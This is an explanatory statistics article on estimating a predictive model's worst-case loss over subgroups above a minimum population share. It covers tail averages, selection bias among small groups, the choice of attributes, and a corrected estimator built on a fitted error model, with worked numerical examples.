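# Estimating a model's worst-case subgroup performance with confidence intervals

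## How badly a model can do on a subgroup, and why this is hard to estimate

Before a predictive model is put to use, an evaluator normally tests it on data that played no part in its training. The model stays fixed during the test. For each case, the evaluator compares the prediction with the true outcome and records a loss (L), a number for how wrong the prediction was. In a yes/no task, the loss can be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For a numerical prediction, such as a drug dose, a common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The main result reported is usually the mean loss over the test data, which equals the error rate when the losses are 0 and 1.

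A model's average error rate doesn't show how its errors are distributed across the population. Suppose a model errs on 40% of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and on 8% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 9.6%, the same as that of a model that errs on 9.6% of every group.

Real models have gaps of this kind. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images, of which it classified 87% correctly. Across the groups defined by the dataset's own labels (sex, age, race, body mass, camera view, other findings), accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups, and in one of these accuracy fell to 61%. The model labelled almost every image in that group positive,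 so it correctly classified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. The clustering had access to the model's predictions, and the trait that best described this group was a positive prediction, so the result is better evidence that low-accuracy groups exist than of which patients are in them.

### Attributes and their combinations

To find out which subgroups a model does badly on, an evaluator has to choose attributes (Z), the variables that may define a subgroup, such as age, region or text length. A subgroup's share is the fraction of the population it makes up. Comparing average losses one attribute at a time can entirely miss a subgroup with high loss.

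*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives an example involving warfarin, a common blood thinner. The right dose can differ between patients by a factor of ten, and doctors have traditionally found it by trial and error. Using a dataset of 4,788 patients, the paper plots the squared error of the best available model for predicting the dose (on the square root of the dose) by age, by race, and by both together. The error looks similar across age groups and across racial groups, but it varies widely across combinations of age and race.

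For example, a population might split into four groups of equal size by age (young or old) and region (north or south). A model might err on 5% of the young in the north and the old in the south, but on 25% of the old in the north and the young in the south. The error rate is then 15% for each age band and each region, so a breakdown by age or region alone would not show that half the population has five times the error rate of the other half.

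An evaluator has good reason to check combinations of attributes, but their number grows very fast. With n yes/no attributes there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten attributes give 1,024. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) works through a case modelled on discrimination in Europe, with three yes/no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. These give 2,592 groups, without counting age. A test set of 5,000 people would have about two people per group on average.

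Real populations are also spread unevenly across subgroups. The Adult income dataset, a standard benchmark in fairness research, holds records on 48,842 people. Yet Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that some of its groups by race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and that many groups by race and ten-year age band contain exactly one. A continuous attribute such as age or income has no complete list of groups to check, since every new cut-off creates another group.

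### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Small groups matter because a group's error rate in the test data is only an estimate of its true error rate, the one an evaluator would find by testing the model on everybody in the group. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth over repeated samples. For a true error rate p and a group of n people it is

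√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's true error rate is 10%, the standard error of the estimated error rate is 0.4 percentage points with a sample of 5,000 people and 4.2 points with a sample of 50. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, wide enough to contain the true value in a stated proportion of repeated samples, usually 95%. The simplest version runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If 5 people in a group of 50 get a wrong prediction, this interval runs from about 2% to 18%. It reflects only one kind of uncertainty, which the software paper *meval* (2025) describes as coming from evaluating the model on a small sample drawn from the overall population. It doesn't account for wrong labels in the test data or changes in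 the population since the sample was drawn.

In practice, confidence intervals for subgroup performance can be very wide. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) compares the performance of heart-ultrasound models across racial groups. For white patients, the 95% interval for balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) is 21 percentage points wide. For the other groups, the widths range from 67 points to 100 points, which covers every possible value.

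Coverage is how often, over repeated samples, an interval contains the true value. The standard formula is meant to give 95% coverage, and a simulation can check this because the true value is known. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports such a check, with coverage of 91.4% for a subgroup of 10 cases and 95.6% for one of 200. The standard formula can therefore work fairly well even at small sizes for a single subgroup chosen in advance. Most of the problems arise when the subgroup is chosen using the data.

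### Why the worst of many groups looks worse than it is

Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% in each of 100 groups of 50 people, so no group is worse than the others. Each group should have 5 errors, give or take 2. But by exact calculation, the worst of the 100 groups will have about 11 errors on average, or 22%, through chance alone. In roughly 92 out of 100 such audits, at least one group will have an observed error rate of 20% or more. An evaluator who checks every group and reports the worst would usually conclude, wrongly, that the model's error rate for that group is at least twice the average.

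An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for choosing the group because it came out worst. If a group has 11 errors in 50, its 95% interval runs from 10.5% to 33.5%, which excludes the true error rate of 10%. The worst group has at least 11 errors in about 61% of audits, so its interval covers the true rate only about 39% of the time. For a group chosen beforehand, coverage is about 88%, which is below the nominal 95% because the group is small and errors are rare.

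The distortion grows as the evaluator divides the data into smaller groups. If the same 5,000 people form 10 groups of 500, the worst group's measured error rate is about 12% on average, which is close to the truth. But as Himmelreich and colleagues point out, the accuracy of a group of one is always either 0 or 1, so with groups of that size a single mistake anywhere in the test set produces a "subgroup" with a 100% error rate.

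Lum and colleagues measured this effect by dividing 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups and computing six common summaries of how unequal a model's performance is, including the gap between the best and the worst group. All six were too high, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. A model can therefore look more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when the true differences are the same.

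Lum and colleagues also tested bootstrap intervals for the variance of accuracy between groups. The bootstrap redraws the test data many times with replacement and recomputes the result each time. With 100 groups of 50 examples and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the 95% intervals contained the true variance in none of 1,000 repetitions. This case is hard because the true variance is zero, so any error in the estimate must be upward. Even when the true accuracies ranged from 10% to 90%, the intervals still contained the true variance only 15.4% of the time. A correction they derived for the bootstrap raised this to 94.9%, but it applies to the variance across a list of groups and does not give the worst group's loss.

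Many evaluators deal with small groups by leaving them out. The meval toolbox, for example, lets the user set a minimum group size. This removes the most erratic estimates, but Lum and colleagues object that it may exclude people who are already marginalized. It also doesn't remove the selection effect among the remaining groups, which appeared in the example above even though every group had 50 members.

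Broad subgroups make the worst case look too mild because they average over the combination of attributes on which the model fails. Narrow subgroups make it look too severe because their measured losses are more affected by chance. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) distinguishes a subgroup with a high observed loss, which may be random noise, from one with a high expected loss.

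### The question the method answers

Li and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the list of groups. It estimates the worst-case loss, W_α, which is the highest average loss over all subgroups that the chosen attributes can define and that make up at least a fraction α of the population. Average loss here means the true average in the population, and the estimate comes with a confidence interval.

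The definition needs both restrictions. Without a minimum share, the worst subgroup could be a single kind of person of whom the data contain almost no examples. If subgroups did not have to be defined by attributes, an evaluator could group together the cases the model got wrong and report an error rate of 100% for that subgroup. At α = 1, the only subgroup is the whole population, so W_α is the ordinary average loss. As α falls, W_α rises or stays the same.

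The evaluator chooses α. For warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest starting from a concrete aim, such as good predictions for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest of those groups makes up about 5% of the data, so they set α at 5%. The result then applies to every subgroup of at least that size, including those the evaluator did not think of. Although there are infinitely many such subgroups, the evaluator only has to estimate a single average over the hardest fraction α of the population.

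There are limits to what any such calculation can reach. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, who address a closely related question, note that reweighting a dataset can change how often events occur in it but cannot supply events that never occurred. Data from an emergency department will not reveal how a model performs in intensive care. (They write the share as 1−α, so a subsample of size 1−α = 0.6 in their notation is α = 0.6 here.)

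### Where it came from

The quantity comes from finance and was later applied to predictive models. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to choose a portfolio with a low conditional value-at-risk, the mean loss in the worst fraction of outcomes, and noted that the technique could also be used outside finance. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) had already set out axioms for a sensible measure of financial risk. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that every measure satisfying those axioms and a technical condition equals a worst-case average over some set of probability distributions. A tail average can therefore equal the worst-case average over a set of populations.

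Distributionally robust optimization, the field their survey covers, had used the other description for decades. Researchers in this field look for decisions that do best under the worst distribution in some set. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Later work, notably by Ben-Tal and others in 2013, replaced sets defined by mean and variance with sets of all distributions close to the observed data. Duchi and colleagues chose a set that is easier to interpret, all subpopulations above a minimum share, and used it to train models that do well on the worst of them.

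The estimator with its confidence interval grew out of research on treatment effects. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, asked whether the average effect found in a study would hold up in every subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the population. One of their examples is how enrolling in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, affects visits to the doctor. In survey data from 2009, the estimated effect among Hispanic US citizens changes sign depending on whether they hold a professional degree.

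To apply this work to models instead of treatments, researchers replaced the treatment effect with the loss of a fixed model. Subbaswamy and colleagues did this in 2021, for a wider class of shifts in which some variables keep their distribution. Li and colleagues published the first version of their method the same year. It fitted a second model to predict the losses from the attributes, and used the predictions without correcting for their errors. The 2024 version adds this correction, and the confidence interval depends on it.

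## All subgroups above a minimum size as a single tail average

To compute a worst-case loss over all large subgroups, an evaluator needs a definition of "subgroup" that works for continuous attributes and needs no list. Li and colleagues use the one that Duchi and colleagues introduced for training, which treats a subgroup as one ingredient of a mixture. Let P be the distribution of the attributes in the population. A distribution Q is a subgroup with share a if the population is a mixture of Q and some remainder Q′:

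P = a·Q + (1 − a)·Q′

The subgroup counts if a is at least α. The worst-case loss is the highest average conditional loss over all the subgroups that count:

W_α = sup over Q of E[μ(Z)], with Z drawn from Q

Women over 70 are a subgroup in this sense, where Q is the distribution of attributes among them and Q′ is the distribution among everyone else. A random half of the women over 70 combined with all men under 30 is also a subgroup. Allowing this kind of partial membership simplifies the mathematics, and the worst subgroup rarely has partial members when the attributes are continuous.

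### Subgroups as shifts in the population

The same definition also describes changes in the population. If Q is a subgroup with share a, then a·Q cannot exceed P anywhere, because the remainder cannot be negative. Any kind of person is therefore at most 1/a times as common in Q as in P, and 1/a is at most 1/α because a is at least α. Conversely, if no kind of person is more than 1/α times as common in Q as in P, then subtracting α·Q from P leaves nothing negative, and dividing the remainder by 1 − α gives a valid Q′. So the subgroups with share at least α are exactly the populations an evaluator can produce by reweighting the attributes by a factor of at most 1/α.

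At α = 25%, for example, W_α covers every future population in which no kind of person is more than four times as common as in the test population. If 10% of the patients in the test population are over 80, the covered populations include a hospital where 40% are. A kind of person may also become rarer or disappear entirely.

Reweighting cannot add people who are missing from the data. For treatment effects, Jeong and Namkoong consider their guarantee meaningful only if the study includes varied subpopulations, although a poor result from an unrepresentative study is still a useful warning.

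The definition also assumes that the average loss at given attributes is the same in Q as in P. This is automatically true for a subgroup of the present population selected only by Z, because μ(z) is the average over everyone with attributes z. It may be false for a new population, or for a group that differs in some trait outside Z. Suppose that among patients of a certain age and sex, a model errs on 5% of the four-fifths who don't smoke and on 30% of the fifth who do, so their conditional loss is 10%. If smoking is not in Z, W_α uses a 10% error rate for all these patients, even though the model would err on 30% of such patients at a clinic for smokers.

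Duchi and colleagues consider the assumption appropriate when human annotators produce the labels from the same inputs the model receives. They warn that in other cases it "may be too optimistic". Their example is a model that predicts reoffending from the type of crime. Without data on income or location, the rate of reoffending for a given type of crime is likely to differ between racial groups, so a worst case over types of crime can understate the loss for one of those groups.

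### Why the worst case is a tail average

The search over all these subgroups reduces to a search for one number. We can describe a subgroup by the fraction h(z) of people with attributes z who belong to it. Each h(z) lies between 0 and 1, and the mean of h over the population is the subgroup's share. We only need to consider subgroups with a share of exactly α, because any Q that satisfies the 1/α limit is also a mixture component with weight α.

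The average loss in such a subgroup is E[h(Z)μ(Z)]/α. Since E[h(Z)] = α, subtracting any number η from the conditional loss and adding it back outside changes nothing:

E[hμ]/α = η + E[h(μ − η)]/α

People whose conditional loss is below η contribute a negative amount to the last term. Leaving them out, and counting everyone above η in full, can only make the right-hand side larger. Writing (x)₊ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise, this gives

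E[hμ]/α ≤ η + E(μ(Z) − η)₊/α

The right-hand side no longer depends on h, so for each η it is an upper bound on the loss of every subgroup at once. The best of these bounds turns out to be exact:

W_α = min over η of { η + E(μ(Z) − η)₊/α }

To check this, set η to q, the value of the conditional loss μ(Z) that a fraction α of the population exceeds, and take the subgroup of everyone with μ(Z) above q. This subgroup has share α. It excludes everyone who would contribute a negative amount and includes everyone else in full, so its average loss equals the bound. No subgroup can be worse, and no other η can give a lower bound.

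An exchange argument gives the same answer. If a subgroup of share α leaves out some people above q, it must include some at or below q, and swapping them raises its average loss. Enlarging the worst subgroup beyond α can't raise the average, because everyone outside it has a conditional loss no higher than anyone inside. If many people have a conditional loss of exactly q, the worst subgroup may need only some of them. Any selection of the right size gives the same W_α, but such ties complicate the confidence interval.

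W_α is thus the tail average of the conditional loss. Rockafellar and Uryasev had used the same minimum for financial losses, which an investor can observe directly. An evaluator observes only the loss on each case and has to estimate the conditional loss with an error model.

### An example with four groups

Suppose a population has four groups and Z records only which group a person belongs to. Group A makes up 50% of the population and has a mean loss of 0.05. Group B makes up 30% with a mean loss of 0.10, group C 15% with 0.20, and group D 5% with 0.40. The average loss is 0.105. To find the worst subgroup of a given size, the evaluator starts with D and adds people from C, then B, then A, until the subgroup is large enough.

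| Minimum share α | Worst subgroup | W_α |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 0.105 |
| 50% | B, C and D | 0.16 |
| 20% | C and D | 0.25 |
| 10% | D and a third of C | 0.30 |
| 5% | D | 0.40 |

At α = 10%, half of the worst subgroup comes from D and half from C, so its loss is 0.30, halfway between 0.40 and 0.20. The formula gives the same result. The threshold q is 0.20 and only D's loss exceeds it, so the bound is 0.20 + (0.05 × 0.20)/0.10 = 0.30. Any other value of η gives a higher bound. For example, η = 0.10 gives 0.40 and η = 0.30 gives 0.35. When α is below 5%, the worst-case loss stays at 0.40 because Z contains nothing that divides D further.

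An evaluator who knows what loss is acceptable, but has no particular subgroup size in mind, can use the table in reverse to find the certificate size α*, the smallest minimum share at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. For α between 5% and 20%, W_α equals 0.20 + 0.01/α, which falls to 0.25 at α = 20%. If the acceptable loss is 0.25, α* is therefore 20%, and every subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the population has an average loss of 0.25 or less. A smaller α* is better because it extends the guarantee to smaller subgroups. Some subgroups below α* may still have an acceptable loss. For example, C alone makes up only 15% of the population and has a loss of 0.20.

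Certificate sizes can be large. Jeong and Namkoong consider a treatment meant to lower some outcome, with effects that vary across people according to a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The treatment works on average, but the mean effect over the worst 90% of people is positive, about +0.095 by the standard formula for a normal tail (the paper gives 0.184). The conclusion that the treatment lowers the outcome is safe only for subgroups that make up about 95% of the population or more.

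W_α also satisfies the axioms for a coherent risk measure, a concept from finance. For predictive models, these require that a model with a higher conditional loss everywhere never gets a better score, that adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the score, that multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the score by it, and that the score is convex, so a blend of two loss profiles never scores worse than the same blend of their scores. Li and colleagues use a known theorem to show that, under mild conditions, every coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses equals a weighted average of W_α over different values of α, or the worst of several such averages. An evaluator who cares equally about the whole population and its worst fifth could average their mean losses, which gives 0.1775 in the four-group example.

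### Choosing the attributes

W_α depends heavily on which attributes Z contains. Adding an attribute can raise W_α but never lower it, because every subgroup that the old attributes could define is still available. If Z contains no attributes, W_α is the average loss for every α.

An evaluator can therefore make a model look better by recording fewer attributes. Suppose the attribute that separates C from D in the example is missing. The two become one group with a share of 20% and a mean loss of 0.25, and W_α at 5% drops from 0.40 to 0.25, although the people in D still have a loss of 0.40. With an acceptable loss of 0.25, the model now passes for subgroups of any size, whereas before it passed only for subgroups with a share of at least 20%.

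At the other extreme, Z contains both the model's inputs and the true outcome. The model is fixed, so the inputs and the outcome together determine the loss on each case, and the conditional loss is simply the loss itself. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the worst subgroup consists of the model's errors, plus correct cases if there are too few errors to fill it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give the resulting formula:

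W_α = min(1, error rate/α)

A model with an error rate of 10% thus has a worst-case error rate of 100% at α = 10%, and of 50% at α = 20%. These figures contain no information beyond the average error rate. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out that if every candidate model has an error rate of at least α, the tail average is 100% for all of them, so it cannot rank them. The same problem can occur when Z doesn't include the outcome, if the attributes are detailed enough to determine it. A whole photograph, for example, usually determines its own label.

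Selecting on the outcome also makes bad luck look like poor performance. Duchi and colleagues illustrate this with a single input x and an outcome whose true average is |x|. In 85% of cases, x is positive and the outcome includes random noise with standard deviation 1. In the other 15%, x is negative and there is no noise. A model that predicts x has the right slope for the positive cases, so its mean absolute error of 0.80 there comes entirely from noise. Its mean absolute error on the negative cases is 1, because it has the wrong slope for them.

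For this model at α = 15%, direct calculation gives a worst-case loss of 1.16 if Z contains only x, so no group defined by x that makes up at least 15% of cases has a higher average loss. If Z also contains the outcome, the worst-case loss is 1.89, but about three-quarters of the worst "subgroup" consists of positive cases that happened to have large noise, and nobody could identify those cases in advance.

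It can still make sense to put the outcome in Z together with a few broad attributes. Li and colleagues did this for models that sort satellite images into 62 types of land use, because error rates differed greatly between types. With region, year and true label in Z, the worst-case loss measures how the models would do if the mix of land uses changed as well as the mix of places and dates. This loss was much higher than with region and year alone. It was still informative, because many images share the same region, year and label, and the models classify some of them correctly.

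Between the extremes, the choice of Z depends on what the evaluator wants the guarantee to cover. For warfarin dosing, Li and colleagues put every available patient characteristic in Z. They call this extra conservative but argue that a dosing model should be safe for all patients, whatever their genes or other illnesses. Duchi and colleagues suggest a narrower choice when only some variables are likely to shift. For example, popular image datasets come mostly from western Europe and the United States, so a developer who wants a model to do equally well across locations might put only location in Z. The evaluator then averages over everything else about the images.

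### Holding some variables fixed

Sometimes the evaluator expects one part of the data to shift while another stays the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a model that diagnoses a disease partly from laboratory tests. Hospitals with similar patients may order those tests differently, which may affect the model's accuracy. Putting both patient characteristics and test orders in Z doesn't isolate this effect, because the worst subgroup may simply contain sicker or older patients. When Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a real diagnostic model at α = 60%, the worst subgroup had a very different age distribution from the full data.

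Their solution is to divide the attributes into fixed variables F, such as age and disease status, and shifting variables S, such as whether a doctor ordered a test. The subgroup must then contain the same fraction α of every kind of patient:

E[h(S, F) | F] = α

This keeps the distribution of F exactly as it was. Within each kind of patient, the worst choice is again the fraction α with the highest conditional loss. The threshold is no longer one number for everybody but a function q(F), which gives each kind of patient its own cut-off, and the worst-case loss is

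E[ q(F) + (μ(S, F) − q(F))₊/α ]

For example, suppose 60% of patients are young and 40% are old, and doctors test 20% of the young and 50% of the old. The model errs on 5% of untested young patients and 15% of tested ones, and on 20% of untested old patients and 30% of tested ones. Its overall error rate is 14.2%.

If everything can shift, the worst half of the population has an error rate of 23%, but 80% of the people in it are old. If the age mix is fixed, the evaluator takes the worst half of each age group separately. The worst half of the young consists of all the tested patients (20% of the young) and some of the untested ones (30% of the young), with an error rate of 9% and a threshold of 5%. The worst half of the old consists only of tested patients, with an error rate of 30% and a threshold of 20%. Weighted by the original age mix, the worst-case error rate is 17.4%. The proportion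 of tested patients is 64% in these two halves combined, double the 32% in the original population.

The constrained figure can never exceed the unconstrained one, because it is a maximum over fewer subgroups. It is also more useful to a hospital that knows its patients but not its future testing policy. However, it is harder to estimate, because the evaluator has to estimate a function q(F) from data instead of a single number.

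Subbaswamy and colleagues also explain when such a shift represents the effect of a real policy change. F must contain enough variables to account for whatever influences both the test orders and what those orders affect. If doctors order tests partly because of symptoms that the data don't record, tested and untested patients of the same age differ in those symptoms too. Reweighting them to change the testing rate then also changes the mix of symptoms, which a new ordering policy would leave the same.

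### Choosing the minimum share

The simplest way to choose α is to use the share of the data that belongs to a group that matters, as Li and colleagues did to arrive at 5% for warfarin. The guarantee depends on this share, which may differ from the group's share of the people who will use the model. If a group makes up 20% of those people but only 8% of the test data, an α of 10% guarantees nothing about it. Jeong and Namkoong therefore recommend a smaller α when the sample is unrepresentative.

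An evaluator more concerned with future shifts can choose α based on the largest plausible change. If no kind of person is likely to become more than three times as common, α can be one third. Data from a second site can make this less of a guess. Subbaswamy and colleagues knew that doctors ordered a certain test for 11% of patients at one hospital and 23% at another. In the worst subgroup of the first hospital's data, the test rate reached 23% at α = 39%, so they used that value to represent a move to the second hospital.

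The amount of data limits how small α can usefully be. Out of 5,000 test cases, only 250 belong to the worst 5%, and the estimate depends mostly on them. When no single α is clearly right, Jeong and Namkoong suggest calculating the worst case for a range of α values and finding the one at which it crosses a critical level. For a predictive model, that α is the certificate size.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

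Even with a careful choice of α, the worst subgroup may represent a shift that would never happen. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, make this objection to the version with fixed variables. In their example, also about laboratory tests, the worst 20% corresponds to a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. They add that a plausible subgroup size is "often non-obvious".

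The problem comes from the factor 1/α. At α = 20%, anything that is true of at least a fifth of some kind of patient can become true of all of them. If doctors test a fifth of healthy patients and leave a fifth of sick patients untested, then W_α covers the absurd hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, and that hospital determines the result if it gives the highest loss. Raising α can help, since at α = 80% a testing rate of 20% can rise only to 25%. But a single α applies to every variable, so raising it to rule out an absurd testing policy also rules out large, realistic changes in other variables. Thams and colleagues instead ask the evaluator to describe how each variable may shift and by how much, which requires more knowledge of the setting.

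Letting fewer variables shift, by choosing a smaller Z or holding some variables fixed, also removes many implausible cases. This did not help in the laboratory example, where the patient mix was already fixed and the testing policy was implausible. The threshold determines who is in the worst subgroup, so in such cases the evaluator can at least inspect that subgroup and judge whether a similar one could occur.

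If W_α is acceptable, then performance is also acceptable under every less extreme shift in the attributes, so it doesn't matter that the worst shift is unrealistic. A bad W_α is ambiguous, because it may come from a shift that will never happen.

The objection is also weaker when the concern is unequal performance in the present population. The people in the worst subgroup already belong to that population, and the model's average loss on them is already high, even if no hospital ever serves only them. But these people may still have little in common. The threshold selects everyone with a high conditional loss, so the worst 10% may combine young patients from one region with old patients from another, and no institution or policy may ever treat them as a group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be "overly conservative" when the attributes have a natural geometry, meaning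 that some combinations of people belong together more than others. They leave defining subgroups that respect this geometry to future work.

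## Estimating the worst-case loss with a model of the errors

Calculating the tail average requires the conditional loss, which an evaluator never observes. If a model misclassifies a 72-year-old woman from the north, her loss in the test data is 1, but the average loss among all people with her attributes might be 0.1 or 0.6. Averaging over people with identical attributes works only when Z has few possible values, because otherwise she may be the only person in the test data with her exact attributes.

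Using the observed losses directly would only pick out the model's errors, so Li and colleagues work in two stages. They first fit an error model (μ̂) that predicts the loss from the attributes, then use its predictions to estimate the tail average. The difficult part is keeping the error model's own mistakes out of that estimate.

### Fitting the error model

The error model is an ordinary regression on the evaluation data, with the attributes Z as inputs and the observed loss L as the target. The evaluator chooses a class of functions m, such as decision trees or neural networks, and looks for the one with the smallest mean squared error, E(L − m(Z))². This criterion leads towards the conditional loss because

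E(L − m(Z))² = E(L − μ(Z))² + E(μ(Z) − m(Z))²

The first term on the right is the scatter of individual losses around the conditional loss, and it does not depend on m. Minimising the left-hand side therefore brings m as close as possible to μ, even though the evaluator never observes μ.

Any learning method that minimises squared error can be used. Li and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees in their simulation, and they suggest deep networks when Z consists of images or text. Subbaswamy and colleagues used kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function and penalises complicated ones. The error model doesn't depend on α, so they fitted it once and used it for every subgroup size. If the chosen class of functions doesn't contain μ, more data won't eliminate the approximation error. A straight line in age, for example, cannot represent a loss that is higher for the youngest and oldest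 patients than for those in between.

An evaluator can compare candidate error models by their squared error on held-out data, but the differences may be small. Take the population from the previous section, in which groups A, B, C and D make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of people and have mean losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. If each loss is 0 or 1, an error model that predicts each group's mean loss exactly has a mean squared error of 0.087. One that ignores the groups and predicts the overall average of 0.105 for everybody has a mean squared error of 0.094, which is only about 8% higher.

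### The plug-in estimate

The simplest way to use the error model is to treat its predictions as the true conditional losses. The plug-in estimate is

min over η of { η + mean of (μ̂(Z) − η)₊/α }

where the mean runs over the evaluation cases. It equals the average of the highest fraction α of the predictions.

The plug-in estimate works well if Z has only a few values and each value has many cases, because the predictions are then group averages. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that in this setting it converges as fast as an ordinary average. Richer attributes require flexible learning methods, which converge more slowly and are often biased. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus (2022) studies the same problem for the people worst affected by a policy change, and warns that the fitted model's faults then carry over to the plug-in estimate.

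One such fault is too much smoothing. Most flexible methods use regularisation, a penalty on complicated fits, which pulls predictions towards the average. Suppose regularisation moves each group's prediction halfway to the overall average of 0.105. The prediction for D falls from 0.40 to 0.2525 and the prediction for C from 0.20 to 0.1525. At α = 20%, the plug-in estimate is then 0.1775, although the true worst-case loss is 0.25. An evaluator who accepts losses up to 0.20 would wrongly pass the model.

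Overfitting has the opposite effect. Suppose a model's error rate is exactly 10% for every kind of person, but the error model has fit noise, so its predictions for new cases vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the highest tenth average 18.8%, so the plug-in estimate at α = 10% is nearly double the true worst-case error rate. The same selection effect makes the worst of many small groups look worse than it is, but here the evaluator selects on noisy predictions instead of noisy group averages.

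### The correction term

To correct the plug-in estimate, the evaluator needs to know how far a small error in μ̂ moves it. Write e(z) = μ̂(z) − μ(z) for the error model's mistake at attributes z. If the mistakes are small, the people with the highest predictions are almost the same as those with the highest conditional losses, and the plug-in estimate is wrong by roughly the average mistake among them:

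plug-in − W_α ≈ E[1{μ(Z) ≥ q} e(Z)]/α

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The mistakes also shift the threshold, but this has almost no effect because the expression being minimised is flat there. Li and colleagues derive the same approximation from a Taylor expansion, using Danskin's theorem, which describes how a minimum changes when the function being minimised changes.

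The evaluator can't observe e(z), but can estimate its average over a group. On cases that played no part in fitting the error model, the difference L − μ̂(Z) has an average of −e(z) at each z. A single difference is very noisy, since L may be 0 or 1, but the noise averages out over many cases. The correction term is therefore

mean of 1{μ̂(Z) ≥ q̂}(L − μ̂(Z))/α

where q̂ is an estimate of the threshold, usually the value that a fraction α of the predictions exceed. Adding this term to the plug-in estimate gives the corrected estimate.

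In the smoothing example, the 20% of cases with the highest predictions come from C and D. Their predictions average 0.1775 and their losses average 0.25 in a large sample, so the correction adds 0.0725 and gives the right answer. In the overfitting example, the selected people have an average prediction of 18.8% but an error rate of only 10%, so the correction subtracts 8.8 percentage points.

The correction only works on cases that were not used to fit the error model. If the error model had memorised the cases it was fitted on, every difference L − μ̂(Z) for those cases would be zero, and so would the correction term. The method therefore divides the data into folds, fitting the error model on some cases and calculating the estimate on others.

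### What the corrected estimate simplifies to

If the evaluator uses the same threshold q̂ in the plug-in part, most of the formula cancels. The term (μ̂ − q̂)₊ can be written as 1{μ̂ ≥ q̂}(μ̂ − q̂). Adding 1{μ̂ ≥ q̂}(L − μ̂) removes the prediction μ̂ and leaves

corrected estimate = q̂ + mean of 1{μ̂(Z) ≥ q̂}(L − q̂)/α

If exactly a fraction α of the cases have predictions of q̂ or more, the two terms containing q̂ alone also cancel, leaving the average observed loss in the group selected by the error model.

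The following table shows ten held-out cases, sorted by their predicted loss. With α = 40%, the evaluator selects the top four.

| Case | Predicted loss μ̂ | Observed loss L | Selected | L − μ̂ if selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | Yes | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 | Yes | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | Yes | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0 | No | |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0 | No | |
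| 7 | 0.10 | 0 | No | |
| 8 | 0.10 | 1 | No | |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0 | No | |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | No | |

The plug-in estimate is the average of the four highest predictions, 0.35. The differences in the last column add up to 0.60, so their mean over all ten cases is 0.06, and dividing by 0.40 gives a correction of 0.15. The corrected estimate is 0.50. The simplified formula with q̂ = 0.20 gives the same number, 0.20 + 0.12/0.40, and so does counting directly, since the model was wrong on two of the four selected cases. Selecting the four highest observed losses instead would have given 0.75, because case 8 would have joined the group merely for being an error. (Ten cases are far too few for a real estimate.)

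In practice q̂ comes from other data and rarely selects exactly the right number of cases. If q̂ were 0.25, it would select only three of these cases, and the formula would give (1 + 0 + 1 + 0.25)/4 = 0.5625, as if a fourth case with a loss of 0.25 had been added. If q̂ were 0.12, it would select six cases, and the formula would subtract 0.12 from their total loss of 2 for each of the two extra cases, giving (2 − 0.24)/4 = 0.44.

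When the share is exactly right, the error model affects the corrected estimate only through its ranking of the cases. Doubling every prediction would double the plug-in estimate but leave the corrected one unchanged. At α = 100%, the ranking doesn't matter either, and the corrected estimate is the ordinary average loss, which is 0.30 in the table, while the predictions average 0.20.

The correction can't fix a bad ranking. If the error model gives C and D the same prediction, the 5% it selects as worst is a random quarter of the two groups combined, with an average loss of 0.25, while the true worst-case loss is 0.40. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn of this problem for small subgroups, where regularisation may smooth away a rare region of high loss unless the dataset is large. This kind of mistake tends to make the estimate too low, because a poor ranking selects the wrong people and no group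 of share α has a higher true average loss than the worst one.

### Where the corrected estimate came from

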